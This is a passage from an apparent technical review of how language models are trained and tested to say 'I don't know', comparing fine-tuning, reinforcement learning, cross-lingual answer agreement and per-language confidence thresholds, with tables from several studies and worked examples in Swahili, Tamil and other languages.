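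Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) used an early version of this recipe in *Alignment for Honesty*. They had the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat model answer each of 8,000 English trivia questions ten times. In their simplest variant, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was right. This is lenient, since a question the model gets right one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing. Another variant, Multisample, made each of the ten answers a separate training example and replaced only the wrong ones with an apology. A question the model got right seven times in ten therefore appeared seven times with an answer and three times with the apology.

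The evaluation compares the model's replies to each question before and after training. Correct abstention (the "prudence score") is the share of questions the trained model declines, out of those it answered correctly neither before nor after training. False abstention (the "over-conservativeness score") is the share it declines out of those it answered correctly before training.

| Version of the model | Correct abstention | False abstention | Accuracy |
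|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Original, with a prompt that allows declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuned, simplest labels | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned, Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning worked better than the prompt, but the most cautious version also declined about one in six questions that the original model had answered correctly. On a different set of English questions, its correct abstention rate was about the same (65%), but its false abstention rate rose to 24%. False abstention can therefore increase when the questions change, even when the language stays the same.

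Newer work often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and is trained to favour those with higher rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) adds a reward for "I don't know" and finds that its size controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards reduced errors without much loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.3, declining gives a higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below 30%. As with the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, this works in Swahili only if the model also estimates that chance well in Swahili.

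Both approaches work better on some errors than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors about subjects the model knows little about from errors in which it produces a wrong answer from real associations with the subject. After a model was trained on 1,000 examples of the first kind, its refusal rate on the second kind fell to about 28%. Training directly on the second kind raised that rate to only 33%. A model that knows who Maathai is but gives a plausible wrong year for her prize would be making an error of this second, harder kind.

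### Measuring whether a claim to know is true

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to judge their own knowledge. For each question, they asked the model for the answer in one conversation, and in another asked it to reply yes or no to "Do you know the answer to the following question?" Because the conversations were separate, the model could not base its yes or no on an answer it had already written.

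The simplest score is the share of questions on which the two replies agree, meaning "yes" with a right answer or "no" with a wrong one. This score can be high without any self-knowledge. One 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, was right on fewer than 2% of Korean questions and nearly always answered "no", so it scored 95%. The researchers therefore rely on a measure from psychology called d′ (d-prime):

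d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that the model claims to know, and the false alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that it claims to know. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A model that leans towards "yes" raises both rates, which does not improve its d′. A d′ of 0 means that the model's claims to know do not indicate whether its answers are correct, and a d′ of 1 is moderate.

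Their training method, ESMA (Evolution Strategy for Metacognitive Alignment), makes many copies of the model with small random changes to the weights and scores each copy on the paired questions. It then moves the original towards the copies that scored best and repeats the process. A copy earns one point for a right answer and one for a yes or no that matches the outcome, so a right answer with "yes" earns 2 and a wrong answer with "yes" earns 0. The point for right answers is needed because the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything when the researchers rewarded only the match.

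On English trivia, ESMA raised d′ for Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.20 to 0.93. Before training, the model claimed to know 58% of the questions it got right and 50% of those it got wrong. Afterwards the figures were 58% and 23%, so nearly all the gain came from fewer false claims. (These rates are calculated from the published results.)

The gain did not depend entirely on the wording of the training prompts. The researchers told the 3-billion-parameter model to reply "I don't know" if it lacked the answer, an instruction not used in training. Its choice to answer or decline then matched its knowledge on 78% of questions, up from 60%. But its accuracy was 41% with this instruction and 51% without it, so the model still gave about a fifth fewer correct answers when it could decline.

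They also taught a model invented facts and then trained it with ESMA on ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the invented facts rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of topics to avoid.

### English training tested in Chinese, Korean and Spanish

Training a model in English to say it does not know may also affect its answers in other languages. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) found that models tuned on English instructions could also follow instructions in other languages, though with substantially lower factual accuracy. English training can also do harm in other languages. For example, instruction tuning made Gemma far more confident in Yoruba but hardly more accurate.

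Park and colleagues tested their English-trained models on MKQA questions in three other languages, with no further training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after ESMA. The English row uses the trivia questions described above. The last two columns are calculated from the published d′, accuracy and agreement scores.

| Language | d′ | Right answers it claimed to know | Wrong answers it claimed to know |
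|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.20 → 0.93 | 58% → 58% | 50% → 23% |
| Chinese | 0.08 → 0.29 | 94% → 99% | 93% → 97% |
| Korean | 0.27 → 0.42 | 35% → 52% | 25% → 36% |
| Spanish | 0.49 → 0.63 | 93% → 85% | 84% → 65% |

The model's claims became a better guide to its answers in all three languages, but the improvement was much smaller than in English. NQ Open is a fairer English comparison than the trivia because MKQA takes its questions from the same source. On NQ Open, d′ rose by 0.60, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 in the three languages.

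The larger problem is that the model too often answers "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer. After training, it got only 6% of the Chinese questions right, yet it answered "yes" for 97% of those it got wrong, slightly more than before. False "yes" answers also became more common in Korean, so training that made the model more careful in English made it less careful in two of the three other languages. A product that declined whenever this model answered "no" would decline almost no questions in Chinese. Probes trained in English had a similar weakness, since their ranking of answers transferred to other languages better than the level of their scores.

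The results for Qwen2.5-3B are also mixed. Its d′ rose by 0.06 in Chinese, 0.12 in Korean and 0.28 in Spanish. The Chinese gain is small enough that it could be due to chance, and the published comparison gives no confidence intervals for these languages. A reinforcement learning method trained on the same English data did better than ESMA in Korean (0.53 against 0.38) but brought no gain in Chinese, so it is unclear which kind of training transfers best.

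These models are very small, and larger models may behave differently. After ESMA, the small models got between 2% and 11% of the MKQA questions right, and with so few right answers, the hit rates are uncertain.

This seems to be the only published experiment that trains a model on English facts to recognise what it does not know and then tests it on factual questions in other languages. None of the three languages is low-resource. According to the literature review in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, the effects of English fine-tuning in general weaken in distant, low-resource languages, and adding a little multilingual data helps. Fine-tuning on translated questions also helped the probes that Xiao and colleagues used to detect false premises, but that does not test whether a model declines to answer.

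Developers also train safety refusals mostly in English, and these refusals can weaken in other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) found that four open models refused 83% to 100% of harmful requests in English but only 5% to 60% in Somali. In Somali, most replies from three of the models were too garbled or off-topic to classify.

### Adapting a model to Greek or French

If English training transfers poorly, a developer might train the model further in the target language. *More Capable, Less Faithful* gives some evidence on how this affects abstention, but it tests mathematics problems rather than factual questions. Its unsolvable problems, translated from an existing English benchmark, lack necessary information or contradict themselves, so a model can tell from the text that they are unsolvable without recalling anything.

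The study compares Llama-3.1-8B with two variants that other developers had adapted, Llama-Krikri to Greek and French-Alpaca to French. Neither adaptation was designed to teach abstention. When the prompt allowed the reply "unsolvable", the original model abstained best in English, while each variant identified more unsolvable problems in its own language than in English. Each variant also wrongly called far more solvable problems unsolvable, again mostly in its own language. The researchers suggest that adaptation lowered the threshold for abstaining in that language, which would mean the models did not get better at telling the two kinds of problem apart.

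False abstention means something different here than it does for factual questions. Llama-Krikri solved only 15% of the solvable Greek problems, and French-Alpaca solved 7% of the French ones, so they would probably have failed many of the solvable problems that they called unsolvable. For a factual question, "I don't know" would have been the right reply in those cases. Still, a model that declines more often after being adapted to Swahili may be declining some questions it could have answered.

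### When English labels are wrong in another language

What a model can recall depends on the language of the question, so "I don't know" labels made in English can be wrong in other languages. The model may be able to answer a question in another language that was labeled "I don't know" in English, or be unable to answer one that it could answer in English.

The more common error probably occurs on questions that the model can answer in English but not in the target language. *NaijaFacts* (2026) asked models about Britain and the United States in English and in four languages of Nigeria (Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa). Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 lost about two thirds of their accuracy in the Nigerian languages, or 28 to 32 points. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 changed by between −6 and +3 points, so the labels would mostly hold for the strongest models. In *Probing Factual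 Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model trained further on Persian text could recall in Persian only a minority of the facts it had learned in English.

Models can also answer a question in another language that they fail in English. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) reports that several models correctly answered Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai comes from, but failed in English, Hindi and Swahili. A developer who labelled that question as unknown based on the English replies would train the model to decline a question it can answer in Arabic.

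Suppose a model can correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions in English and 350 in Swahili, including 320 that it can answer in both languages. If a developer translates the questions into Swahili and keeps the English labels, 280 questions that the model cannot answer in Swahili will be labeled as known, and 30 that it can answer will be labeled as unknown. A model that followed these labels perfectly would answer 600 questions in Swahili and get 280 of them wrong, an error rate of 47%.

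The 280 questions may do further damage by training the model to give answers it has no basis for. Yang and colleagues saw signs of this in English when they fine-tuned the same model to give the reference answer wherever it had failed. The model could hardly have known the answers to about a quarter of the training questions. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions, which it had answered correctly before the fine-tuning, fell to 87.7%.

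Keeping the training questions in English avoids these false labels because the developer tests and trains the model in the same language. If the model learns to decline when its recall is weak, as the experiment with invented facts suggests, that rule could also work in Swahili. But if it also learns to decline questions on particular subjects, it may do so even in a language where it knows more about them.

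Developers can also make new labels by asking the model the questions in the target language, but any grading errors then carry over into the training data. If the grader rejects a correct Hindi answer because of a spelling variant, the question gets an "I don't know" label, and the model learns to withhold a correct answer. A speaker of the language should check a sample of the questions labelled unknown before training starts.

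### Testing each language before and after tuning

The test needs questions that are absent from the training set, including some from local sources. To find out what the original model can answer in each language, the developer first asks it for its best guess at every question, with no option to decline, and grades the guesses. The developer then gives the original and the fine-tuned model the same questions, with the same permission to say "I don't know". The original model gets this permission too because a prompt alone can produce a good deal of abstention, as it did in the 2023 study.

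Suppose the original model guesses 300 of 500 questions correctly in English and 100 of 500 in Swahili.

| Language | Model | Correct abstention | False abstention | Errors among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Original | 30% | 10% | 34% |
| English | Fine-tuned | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| Swahili | Original | 15% | 10% | 79% |
| Swahili | Fine-tuned | 40% | 30% | 77% |

After tuning, the model declines 38% of all Swahili questions and 30% of the English ones. But in Swahili it withholds almost as large a share of its right answers as of its wrong ones, and the answers it still gives are hardly more reliable than before. Its d′ stays at about 0.3 in Swahili, while in English it rises from 0.8 to 1.5. A report that gave only abstention rates would wrongly suggest that the model is more careful in Swahili.

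Small samples affect the false abstention rate most, because it covers only questions that the model can answer. With 100 such questions in Swahili, a rate of 30% has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The 10-point difference between correct and false abstention in the last row is just under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. If the model answers 10% of questions correctly in a language, the test needs 1,000 questions to include 100 that it can answer.

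The developer can use the parallel questions to help find the cause of false abstention. If the model mostly declines Swahili questions that it could answer in Swahili but not in English, the English labels are the likely cause, and the developer should make new ones in Swahili. If it declines questions that it can answer in both languages, its threshold for declining is probably too low in Swahili.

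A model trained to abstain with a fixed English apology may give the same apology when asked a question in Swahili, so the test should count abstentions in the wrong language separately.

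## Comparing answers in several languages to decide when to abstain

A developer can make a model abstain without further training by asking it the same question in several languages and withholding an answer if the responses disagree. If the model has learned the year Wangari Maathai won the Nobel Peace Prize, it should give that year in every language. If it hasn't, it may give 2004 in English, 2006 in Swahili and 2002 in Hindi.

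### From several answers to one decision

The system translates the user's question into the other languages and asks the model each version in a separate call. As with repeated samples in one language, it converts the answers to one script, calendar and number format, then scores how well they agree. If the score reaches a cut-off, the system gives the most common answer in the user's language. Otherwise it abstains.

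Each language should be queried in a separate call, because a model that works through several languages in one reply tends to repeat its first answer. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin et al., 2026) found that the answer stayed the same after the first language in 99% of such replies.

The simplest agreement score is again the share of answers that match the most common one. Another is the share of language pairs that agree. If four of five languages say 2004 and one says 2006, the first score is 0.8 and the second is 0.6, because six of the ten pairs agree. A weakness of the pair score is that it can be higher when there is a strong rival answer. If three languages say 2004 and the other two both say 2006, the pair score is 0.4, but if the other two name different years, it is only 0.3.

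*MKA* (Duwal, 2025) tested a full pipeline on multiple-choice exam questions in six languages, with 200 questions per language and five models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. A translation program translated each question into six other languages and translated the answers back. The pipeline picked the answer most similar to the others and scored it by its average similarity to them, multiplying similarities above 0.8 by 1.5. This score can reach 1.5, so it is not a probability. Similarity is also a crude test for short answers, because different answers such as "2004" and "2006" can share most of their characters.

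The table compares the best result from asking once with the best result from the pipeline. The pipeline's score is the share of questions on which it either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer, multiplied by its coverage.

| Question language | Asking once | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.245 | 0.420 |
| English | 0.620 | 0.716 |
| Indonesian | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| Swahili | 0.285 | 0.342 |
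| Japanese | 0.515 | 0.455 |
| Yoruba | 0.390 | 0.294 |

The gains are probably smaller than they look. Duwal chose the cut-offs on the same questions used for testing and compared the best of 15 pipeline set-ups with the best of five models. Abstaining can also raise the score when it is unrelated to what the model knows. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, got only 5.5% of the Bengali questions right when asked once, which suggests faulty grading or answer extraction. Declining half of the questions at random would have raised its score to 0.25, compared with about 0.32 for the pipeline.

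Duwal suggests that poor translation explains the loss in Yoruba. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations, the translation program scored 13.8 from English into Yoruba and 37.9 into Swahili. Even a subtle translation error can make a model's answers differ between languages. Peter and colleagues found an English problem in which every second glass costs 60% of the price, while in the German version every additional glass costs 60%. A model that solves both versions correctly will give two different answers, so the system will abstain on a question that the model can answer.

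### When every language repeats the same mistake

Agreement between languages is useful only if the model makes different mistakes in different languages. Suppose it is right 60% of the time in each of three languages, the outcomes are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The three answers then agree on 0.6³ = 22% of the questions, and they are always right when they agree.

Now suppose that on 20% of the questions the model gives the same wrong answer in all three languages. To be right 60% of the time overall, it must be right on 75% of the remaining questions in each language. If its correctness on those questions is independent across languages, it is right in all three on 0.8 × 0.75³ = 34% of all questions. The answers then agree on 54% of the questions, and only 34/54 = 63% of those answers are right. The system declines to answer almost half of the questions, but its accuracy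 on the rest is only 3 points higher than that of any one language.

| Rule for answering | Wrong answers never match: answered | Wrong answers never match: right | 20% shared mistakes: answered | 20% shared mistakes: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 22% | 100% | 54% | 63% |
| At least two agree | 65% | 100% | 88% | 77% |

When a model makes the same mistakes across languages, the stricter rule gives less accurate answers than the looser one. These mistakes all pass both rules, but the stricter rule discards many right answers. A developer who raises the cut-off to reduce errors would therefore make the remaining answers less reliable.

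Models make some of the same mistakes in different languages. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) compared answers to the same medical exam questions in Polish and English. When a model was wrong in both languages, it gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it had picked at random among the four wrong options.

*From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024) reasons that a model may have learned a right answer separately from text in each language, but is much less likely to have learned the same wrong answer separately, because both bodies of text would need to contain the same error. A shared mistake therefore suggests that the model draws on one store of knowledge in both languages, in which case the second language adds little independent evidence.

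A developer can measure the problem by asking parallel questions with known answers and counting how often all the languages give the same wrong answer. An overall consistency score does not show this number, because it counts shared right and shared wrong answers alike. With 200 questions, the example above would produce about 108 unanimous answers, and their accuracy of 63% would have a standard error of about 5 points.

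### Feedback in related languages

Feng and colleagues compare feedback on one answer instead of comparing several answers. The model answers the question once, then writes a paragraph of feedback on that answer in each of three languages. It then uses all the feedback to judge whether the answer is true or false, and the system abstains if the model judges the answer false.

Feng and colleagues developed this method after finding that, with the multilingual model Aya-13B, existing abstention strategies did 8.4% worse on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. For feedback, they picked the three languages closest to that of the question, measuring closeness as the average distance over six traits, such as syntax, ancestry and geography, in a language database.

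The tests used machine-translated versions of MMLU and of Hellaswag, a test of everyday common sense. The measure, abstain accuracy, is the share of questions on which the model either keeps a right answer or declines to give a wrong one. The table gives the average over seven low-resource South Asian languages.

| Feedback languages | Aya-13B, MMLU | Aya-13B, Hellaswag | GPT-4, MMLU | GPT-4, Hellaswag |
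|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.551 | 0.501 | 0.613 | 0.478 |
| English | 0.599 | 0.527 | 0.617 | 0.421 |
| Three random | 0.583 | 0.551 | 0.631 | 0.457 |
| Three related | 0.635 | 0.577 | 0.678 | 0.592 |

Feedback in related languages scored highest in every column. The largest reported gain over earlier methods, 9.2%, appears to be relative, since GPT-4's score on MMLU rose from 0.621 with the best earlier method to 0.678, or 5.7 points. The extra languages were unnecessary for high-resource languages in that test, where GPT-4 scored 0.789 with English feedback and 0.785 with feedback in related languages.

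A model that would get 40% of the questions right if it answered them all would score 0.60 by declining every one, so a score of 0.635 may reflect little skill at deciding when to abstain.

GPT-4 classified each set of three feedback paragraphs as similar, complementary, conflicting or unrelated, and abstain accuracy was highest for the conflicting sets. Feedback in related languages conflicted more often, while feedback in a single language was often redundant.

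Cultural closeness mattered more than any linguistic trait. When Feng and colleagues chose languages from the same cultural cluster in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, the average for low-resource languages rose from 0.443 to 0.532, while the average for high-resource languages barely changed. Letting the model propose the languages gave 0.436, no better than the default choice.

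The researchers also tested whether a system could decide whether to abstain in English and reuse that decision in other languages. In a group of three related languages, 74.5% of abstentions occurred in at least two of the languages, compared with 48.1% in a group of unrelated languages. A decision to abstain in English is therefore a weak guide to whether the model should abstain in Swahili.

### Where feedback in one language was enough

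Feedback can also be wrong, so *CausalAbstain* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) tries to filter out unhelpful feedback. The model judges its answer true or false three times without feedback and three times after feedback in each language. The method measures how far the verdicts without feedback are from an even split between true and false, and how far feedback in each language moves them. If the second distance is larger for any language, the system takes a majority vote over all the feedback verdicts. Otherwise it uses the verdicts given without feedback.

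Under the published formulas, this filter should never change the decision. Suppose all three verdicts without feedback are "true". If feedback makes most of them "false", the verdicts have crossed an even split. They have therefore moved further than their original distance from that split, so the system follows the feedback. If most verdicts stay "true", the votes with and without feedback give the same result. The argument also holds for several languages, so the method should match a plain majority vote over the verdicts given with feedback.

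The results partly fit this. On Hellaswag, the method and the plain vote scored the same in 11 of the 16 model-language pairs. On MMLU, the method scored about 2 points higher for both models tested. That lead must come from something else, such as separate sampling runs or the way the researchers counted unusable verdicts.

Sun and colleagues report that the multilingual version beat the strongest competing method in four of six settings. Their comparison of feedback languages is more useful than the filter. The table gives abstain accuracy on Hellaswag across eight languages.

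| Feedback languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4o | Aya-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.564 |
| English | 0.588 | 0.723 | 0.577 |
| Random | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.570 |
| Related | 0.583 | 0.754 | 0.612 |

For GPT-4o, feedback in the question's own language was almost as good as feedback in related languages. For ChatGPT, English feedback alone was enough, and feedback in the question's own language was no better than no feedback (0.514). Only Aya clearly benefited from feedback in several related languages. The best choice depends on the model, so a developer should try the cheaper single-language versions first.

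### Agreement follows confidence in the source language

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, studied why a model fails to recall in one language a fact that it learned in another. The model's most likely answer in the second language may be different, or it may be the same but less probable. Their running example is the founding year of Kreeda Bharti, an organisation described in a Hindi article. Gemini 2.5 Flash confidently gave the correct year, 1992, in Hindi, but its answers in other languages were spread around that year.

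The researchers sampled ten answers per question from each of five models. They used ECLeKTic, whose questions come from single-language articles, and a version of MMLU that mixes languages within a question. As they combined more samples, the answers in different languages became more alike. They estimate that 90% to 95% of the questions fit the explanation that the model prefers the same answer across languages, but less strongly in some.

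If so, confidence in the source language limits how far the other languages can stray. Let p be the model's probability for its favourite answer in the source language, m the number of possible answers, and γ a number up to 1 that shows how sharply the model separates answers in the other language compared with the source. The probability of the same answer in the other language is then at least

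1 / (1 + (m − 1)^(1−γ) × ((1 − p)/p)^γ)

With ten possible answers and γ = 0.5, a source confidence of 0.6 guarantees only 0.29 in the other language, while 0.9 guarantees 0.50 and 0.99 guarantees 0.77. In the experiments, the most common answers in the two languages also matched more often when the model was more confident in the source language.

This supports using agreement as a sign of confidence, but it also explains the shared mistakes. If a model's most likely answer is the same in every language, its answers will agree even when they are wrong, and adding languages or samples will make the wrong answer look better supported. Piratla and colleagues limit their conclusion to languages with enough training text, so it may not hold where a model can barely interpret the question.

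Their Kreeda Bharti example also shows the risk of relying on one fixed answer per language. With randomness switched off, Gemini always answered 1986, but its answers at the default setting averaged 1991.7. Sampling a few answers per language better shows what the model tends to say.

### Facts the model knows in only one language

Agreement across languages is a poor guide for facts that a model can recall in only one language. Suppose a system asks a question in five languages and the model knows the answer only in Spanish. If all five answers differ, the agreement score is 0.2 and the system abstains. If the other four answers are the same plausible but wrong guess, the score is 0.8 and the system gives that guess.

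Diskind and colleagues give an example of such a guess. They asked a model, in Italian, where the Argentine jurist Rubén Saúl Stiglitz earned his law degree. When the model worked through English, it wrongly named the University of Buenos Aires. When it recognised the name as Hispanic and worked through Spanish, it gave the right answer, the National University of La Plata.

The table shows how often each strategy gave the right answer. The broadly known facts come from CLIKE, a set of Wikidata facts that Wikipedia covers in all 13 languages tested, and the local facts come from ECLeKTic. Where the study tried several ways of combining answers, the table gives the best one.

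| Strategy | Broadly known facts | Local facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer in the question's language | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| 13 answers in the question's language | 64.0% | 50.6% |
| One answer through English | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| One answer in a language the model picks | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| One answer in each language of a fixed set | 72.3% | 54.0% |
| 13 answers in languages the model picks | 75.0% | 59.3% |

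Strategies that let the model pick a language also prompted it to consider where the fact came from. For local facts, this worked slightly better than giving the model the article's actual language, which gave 51.0%.

For 79% of the local questions, at least one language in the fixed set gave the right answer, but the best rule for combining the answers was right on only 54%. Diskind and colleagues caution that the 79% is optimistic, because with enough attempts some answers are right by luck.

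Researchers tested a rule that could choose an answer given by only a few languages, hoping to get more local facts right. It was right on 54.0% of the local questions, compared with 53.4% for a majority vote, a difference within the margin of error. On broadly known facts, the majority vote was 0.2 points ahead. Choosing suitable languages for each question made a bigger difference than changing how the answers were combined.

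Diskind and colleagues measured accuracy and did not let the system abstain. Strategies that choose languages for each question have an advantage for abstention, because the answers come from languages in which the model is more likely to know the fact. Using agreement among these answers to decide when to abstain should be less likely to penalise local knowledge, but no result confirms this yet.

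### Several languages or several samples

Asking 13 times in one language takes about as many calls as asking once in 13 languages, so the table above is also a fair test of whether using several languages helps. Using several languages added 8 points on broadly known facts and 3 on local ones. The right answer appeared at least once for 86% of the broadly known facts with several languages, compared with 76% with repeated samples in one language.

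The evidence on abstention is more mixed. Feng and colleagues compared feedback in related languages with older methods, including one that samples answers in the question's own language and abstains when too few agree. With GPT-4 in low-resource languages, feedback had higher abstain accuracy than sampling on both MMLU (0.678 against 0.591) and Hellaswag (0.592 against 0.566). In high-resource languages, feedback did better on MMLU (0.785 against 0.735) but worse on Hellaswag (0.722 against 0.759). Extra languages therefore seem most useful when the model handles the user's language poorly.

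The methods differ in cost. The following counts assume three languages and leave out the translation of questions and answers.

| Method | Model calls per question |
|---|---|
| Comparing one answer per language | 3 |
| Feedback in related languages | 5 |
| *CausalAbstain* | 22 |

*CausalAbstain* needs one model call for the answer, three for verdicts without feedback, nine for feedback and nine for verdicts with feedback. Feng and colleagues cut the cost of feedback by having GPT-4 answer and the smaller Aya-13B write the feedback. This also raised GPT-4's average in low-resource languages from 0.678 to 0.715, but it could hurt performance in high-resource ones.

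Putting translations of the question into one prompt takes even less compute. Piratla and colleagues measured how often a model was right in both the source language and another one. With five translations added to the prompt, this rate rose from 50.9% to 54.8% for GPT-5 and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. They used translations from the dataset, which a product would not have. The method also produces only one answer, so the system cannot measure agreement between answers.

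### Which languages to consult

Choosing the language in which a model seems most certain, instead of comparing its answers across languages, worked poorly in *1+1>2* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024). The researchers computed the entropy and perplexity of the question and of Llama-2-7B's answer in each language, both of which measure how predictable the model finds the text, and trained classifiers to pick the best language from these numbers. The classifiers were right no more than 60% of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing. They blame the model's overconfidence in wrong answers. Differences in how text in each language is split into tokens may also have made the numbers hard to compare. The test covered one small model from 2023.

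Two simpler steps worked better in their study, which covered English and Chinese. A small classifier first flagged questions about topics that text in the user's language rarely covers, and the language model then named a better language. GPT-4's accuracy on one set of translated English questions rose from 48% to 64% in Chinese. When 5% of the questions needed another language, the classifier cut the average time per question from more than 9 seconds to less than 6.5.

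The languages that give the best feedback may not be the best ones for an agreement score, which relies on mistakes being independent across languages. Using their SWORD test of true and false statements, Park and colleagues measured how much the sets of correctly judged statements overlapped between languages. On false statements, the languages clustered strongly into Western and Asian groups for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, so a model that judged a statement correctly in French was likely to do so in Spanish too. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little such clustering. For the first two models, agreement among French, Spanish and Italian may therefore be weaker evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among French, Korean and Hindi.

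But a distant language doesn't help if the model or the translator handles it badly. In Duwal's test, the largest model scored 0.716 on English questions when it used high-resource languages for comparison and 0.479 with low-resource ones. Duwal grouped languages only by resource level, so the result does not show whether unrelated languages give a better agreement score than related ones.

For Swahili questions about East Africa, a reasonable first set of languages is Swahili, English and a third that the model knows well and local sources use, such as French for Burundi. The developer can then replace one language at a time and compare how often unanimous answers are wrong on a few hundred Swahili questions with known answers. The test should also include three samples per question in Swahili alone, because extra languages are worth using only if they catch mistakes that repeated sampling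 misses.

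## Setting an abstention threshold and checking it in each language

A system can use any of these confidence scores, including agreement between languages, to decide when to abstain by answering only when the score reaches a threshold. Developers usually choose the lowest threshold that meets an error target, such as "at most 5% of the answers given may be wrong", because a lower threshold lets the system answer more questions.

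### Fitting a threshold to an error target

To fit a threshold, the developer grades the model's best guess on each question in a set, sorts the guesses by confidence, and works down from the most confident, tracking the share of guesses so far that are wrong. The threshold is the lowest confidence at which that share is still within the target error rate. The table gives an invented example with 200 questions in each language.

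| Threshold | English: answered | English: errors | Swahili: answered | Swahili: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 (50%) | 2 (2%) | 50 (25%) | 2 (4%) |
| 0.90 | 140 (70%) | 5 (4%) | 90 (45%) | 8 (9%) |
| 0.80 | 160 (80%) | 9 (6%) | 130 (65%) | 20 (15%) |

With a 5% target error rate, the English threshold is 0.90. In Swahili, the same threshold gives fewer answers and more than twice the error rate. A threshold of 0.95 would meet the target in Swahili, but the system would answer only a quarter of the questions.

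### Decision models and their questions

Three studies from late 2026 tested how thresholds set in English perform in other languages. All three used decision models, which are language models tuned to return a probability for each option of a fixed question, such as which tool to call or whether a message is harmful. The application acts on the top option if its probability reaches the threshold, and otherwise passes the request to a person or another model. TypeSafe AI's Jev was the first such product, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity now offer their own.

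Few of the questions in these studies are factual. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, two of the 19 sets of parallel questions are translated exams that test knowledge. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) has no factual questions. Its main test set, MASSIVE, contains requests to a voice assistant, which the model has to sort into 59 intents such as "set an alarm". *XDecideBench* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) includes exam questions but tests thresholds only on MASSIVE and on XNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The results therefore apply only indirectly to a question such as when Maathai won her prize, especially if the model has to write the answer itself.

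### An English threshold in Tamil

For each of 25 models, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* set the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted English answers were 95% accurate, then applied it to the same questions in 13 other languages. On average, 85% of the English answers passed. Outside English, confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy, so too many wrong answers still passed. The last column of the table shows how many answers would pass at 95% accuracy if the threshold were fitted separately in each language.

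| Language | Accuracy of accepted answers, English threshold | Coverage, own threshold at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0% | 85% |
| German | 93.6% | 80% |
| Arabic | 92.4% | 72% |
| Swahili | 90.6% | 62% |
| Tamil | 90.0% | 60% |
| Average of the 13 | 92.6% | 73% |

In Tamil, the English threshold raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, while coverage fell only to 80%, so out of 100 questions the models answered 80 and got about 8 wrong. With their own Tamil thresholds, they would answer 60 and get 3 wrong. The stricter thresholds therefore withhold 20 more answers, about 15 of them right and 5 wrong. Under the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, this is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than three times the credit for a right one. These figures are averages over 25 models, so the split is approximate.

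Fitting a temperature in each language has nearly the same effect as fitting a threshold in each, because neither changes the order of the scores much. With the English temperature, these models were 2.1 points underconfident in the other languages, so a fixed threshold would withhold too many answers there. The scores also separated correct from incorrect answers less well in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.853, compared with 0.895 for the same questions in English.

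The English threshold would probably fail by more on factual questions, because overconfidence on the knowledge tasks grew by 8.4 points between English and Tamil, compared with 2.7 points over all tasks. The choice of model also matters, since models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy in Tamil, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0.

### More errors on one task, fewer answers on another

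In Tamil, the English threshold failed mostly by allowing extra errors, but an English threshold can also fail by withholding right answers. Šuppa and Kopčan used 250 English decisions per task to fit thresholds for a 5% error rate, then applied them in eleven other languages. On XNLI, the six models they could assess had error rates of 2.3% to 5.1% in English and 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French. The rates were higher in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, where one small model, Kev-4B, averaged 22.4%.

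On MASSIVE, error rates mostly stayed near the target, but the models answered much less often. Jev accepted 46.8% of its English decisions and 10.8% of its Swahili ones. One possible reason for the difference from XNLI is the number of options. A model that is unsure among MASSIVE's 60 intents can give each one a low probability, but with XNLI's three options its top probability can't fall below a third. Šuppa and Kopčan caution that their results cannot separate the effects of task and translation.

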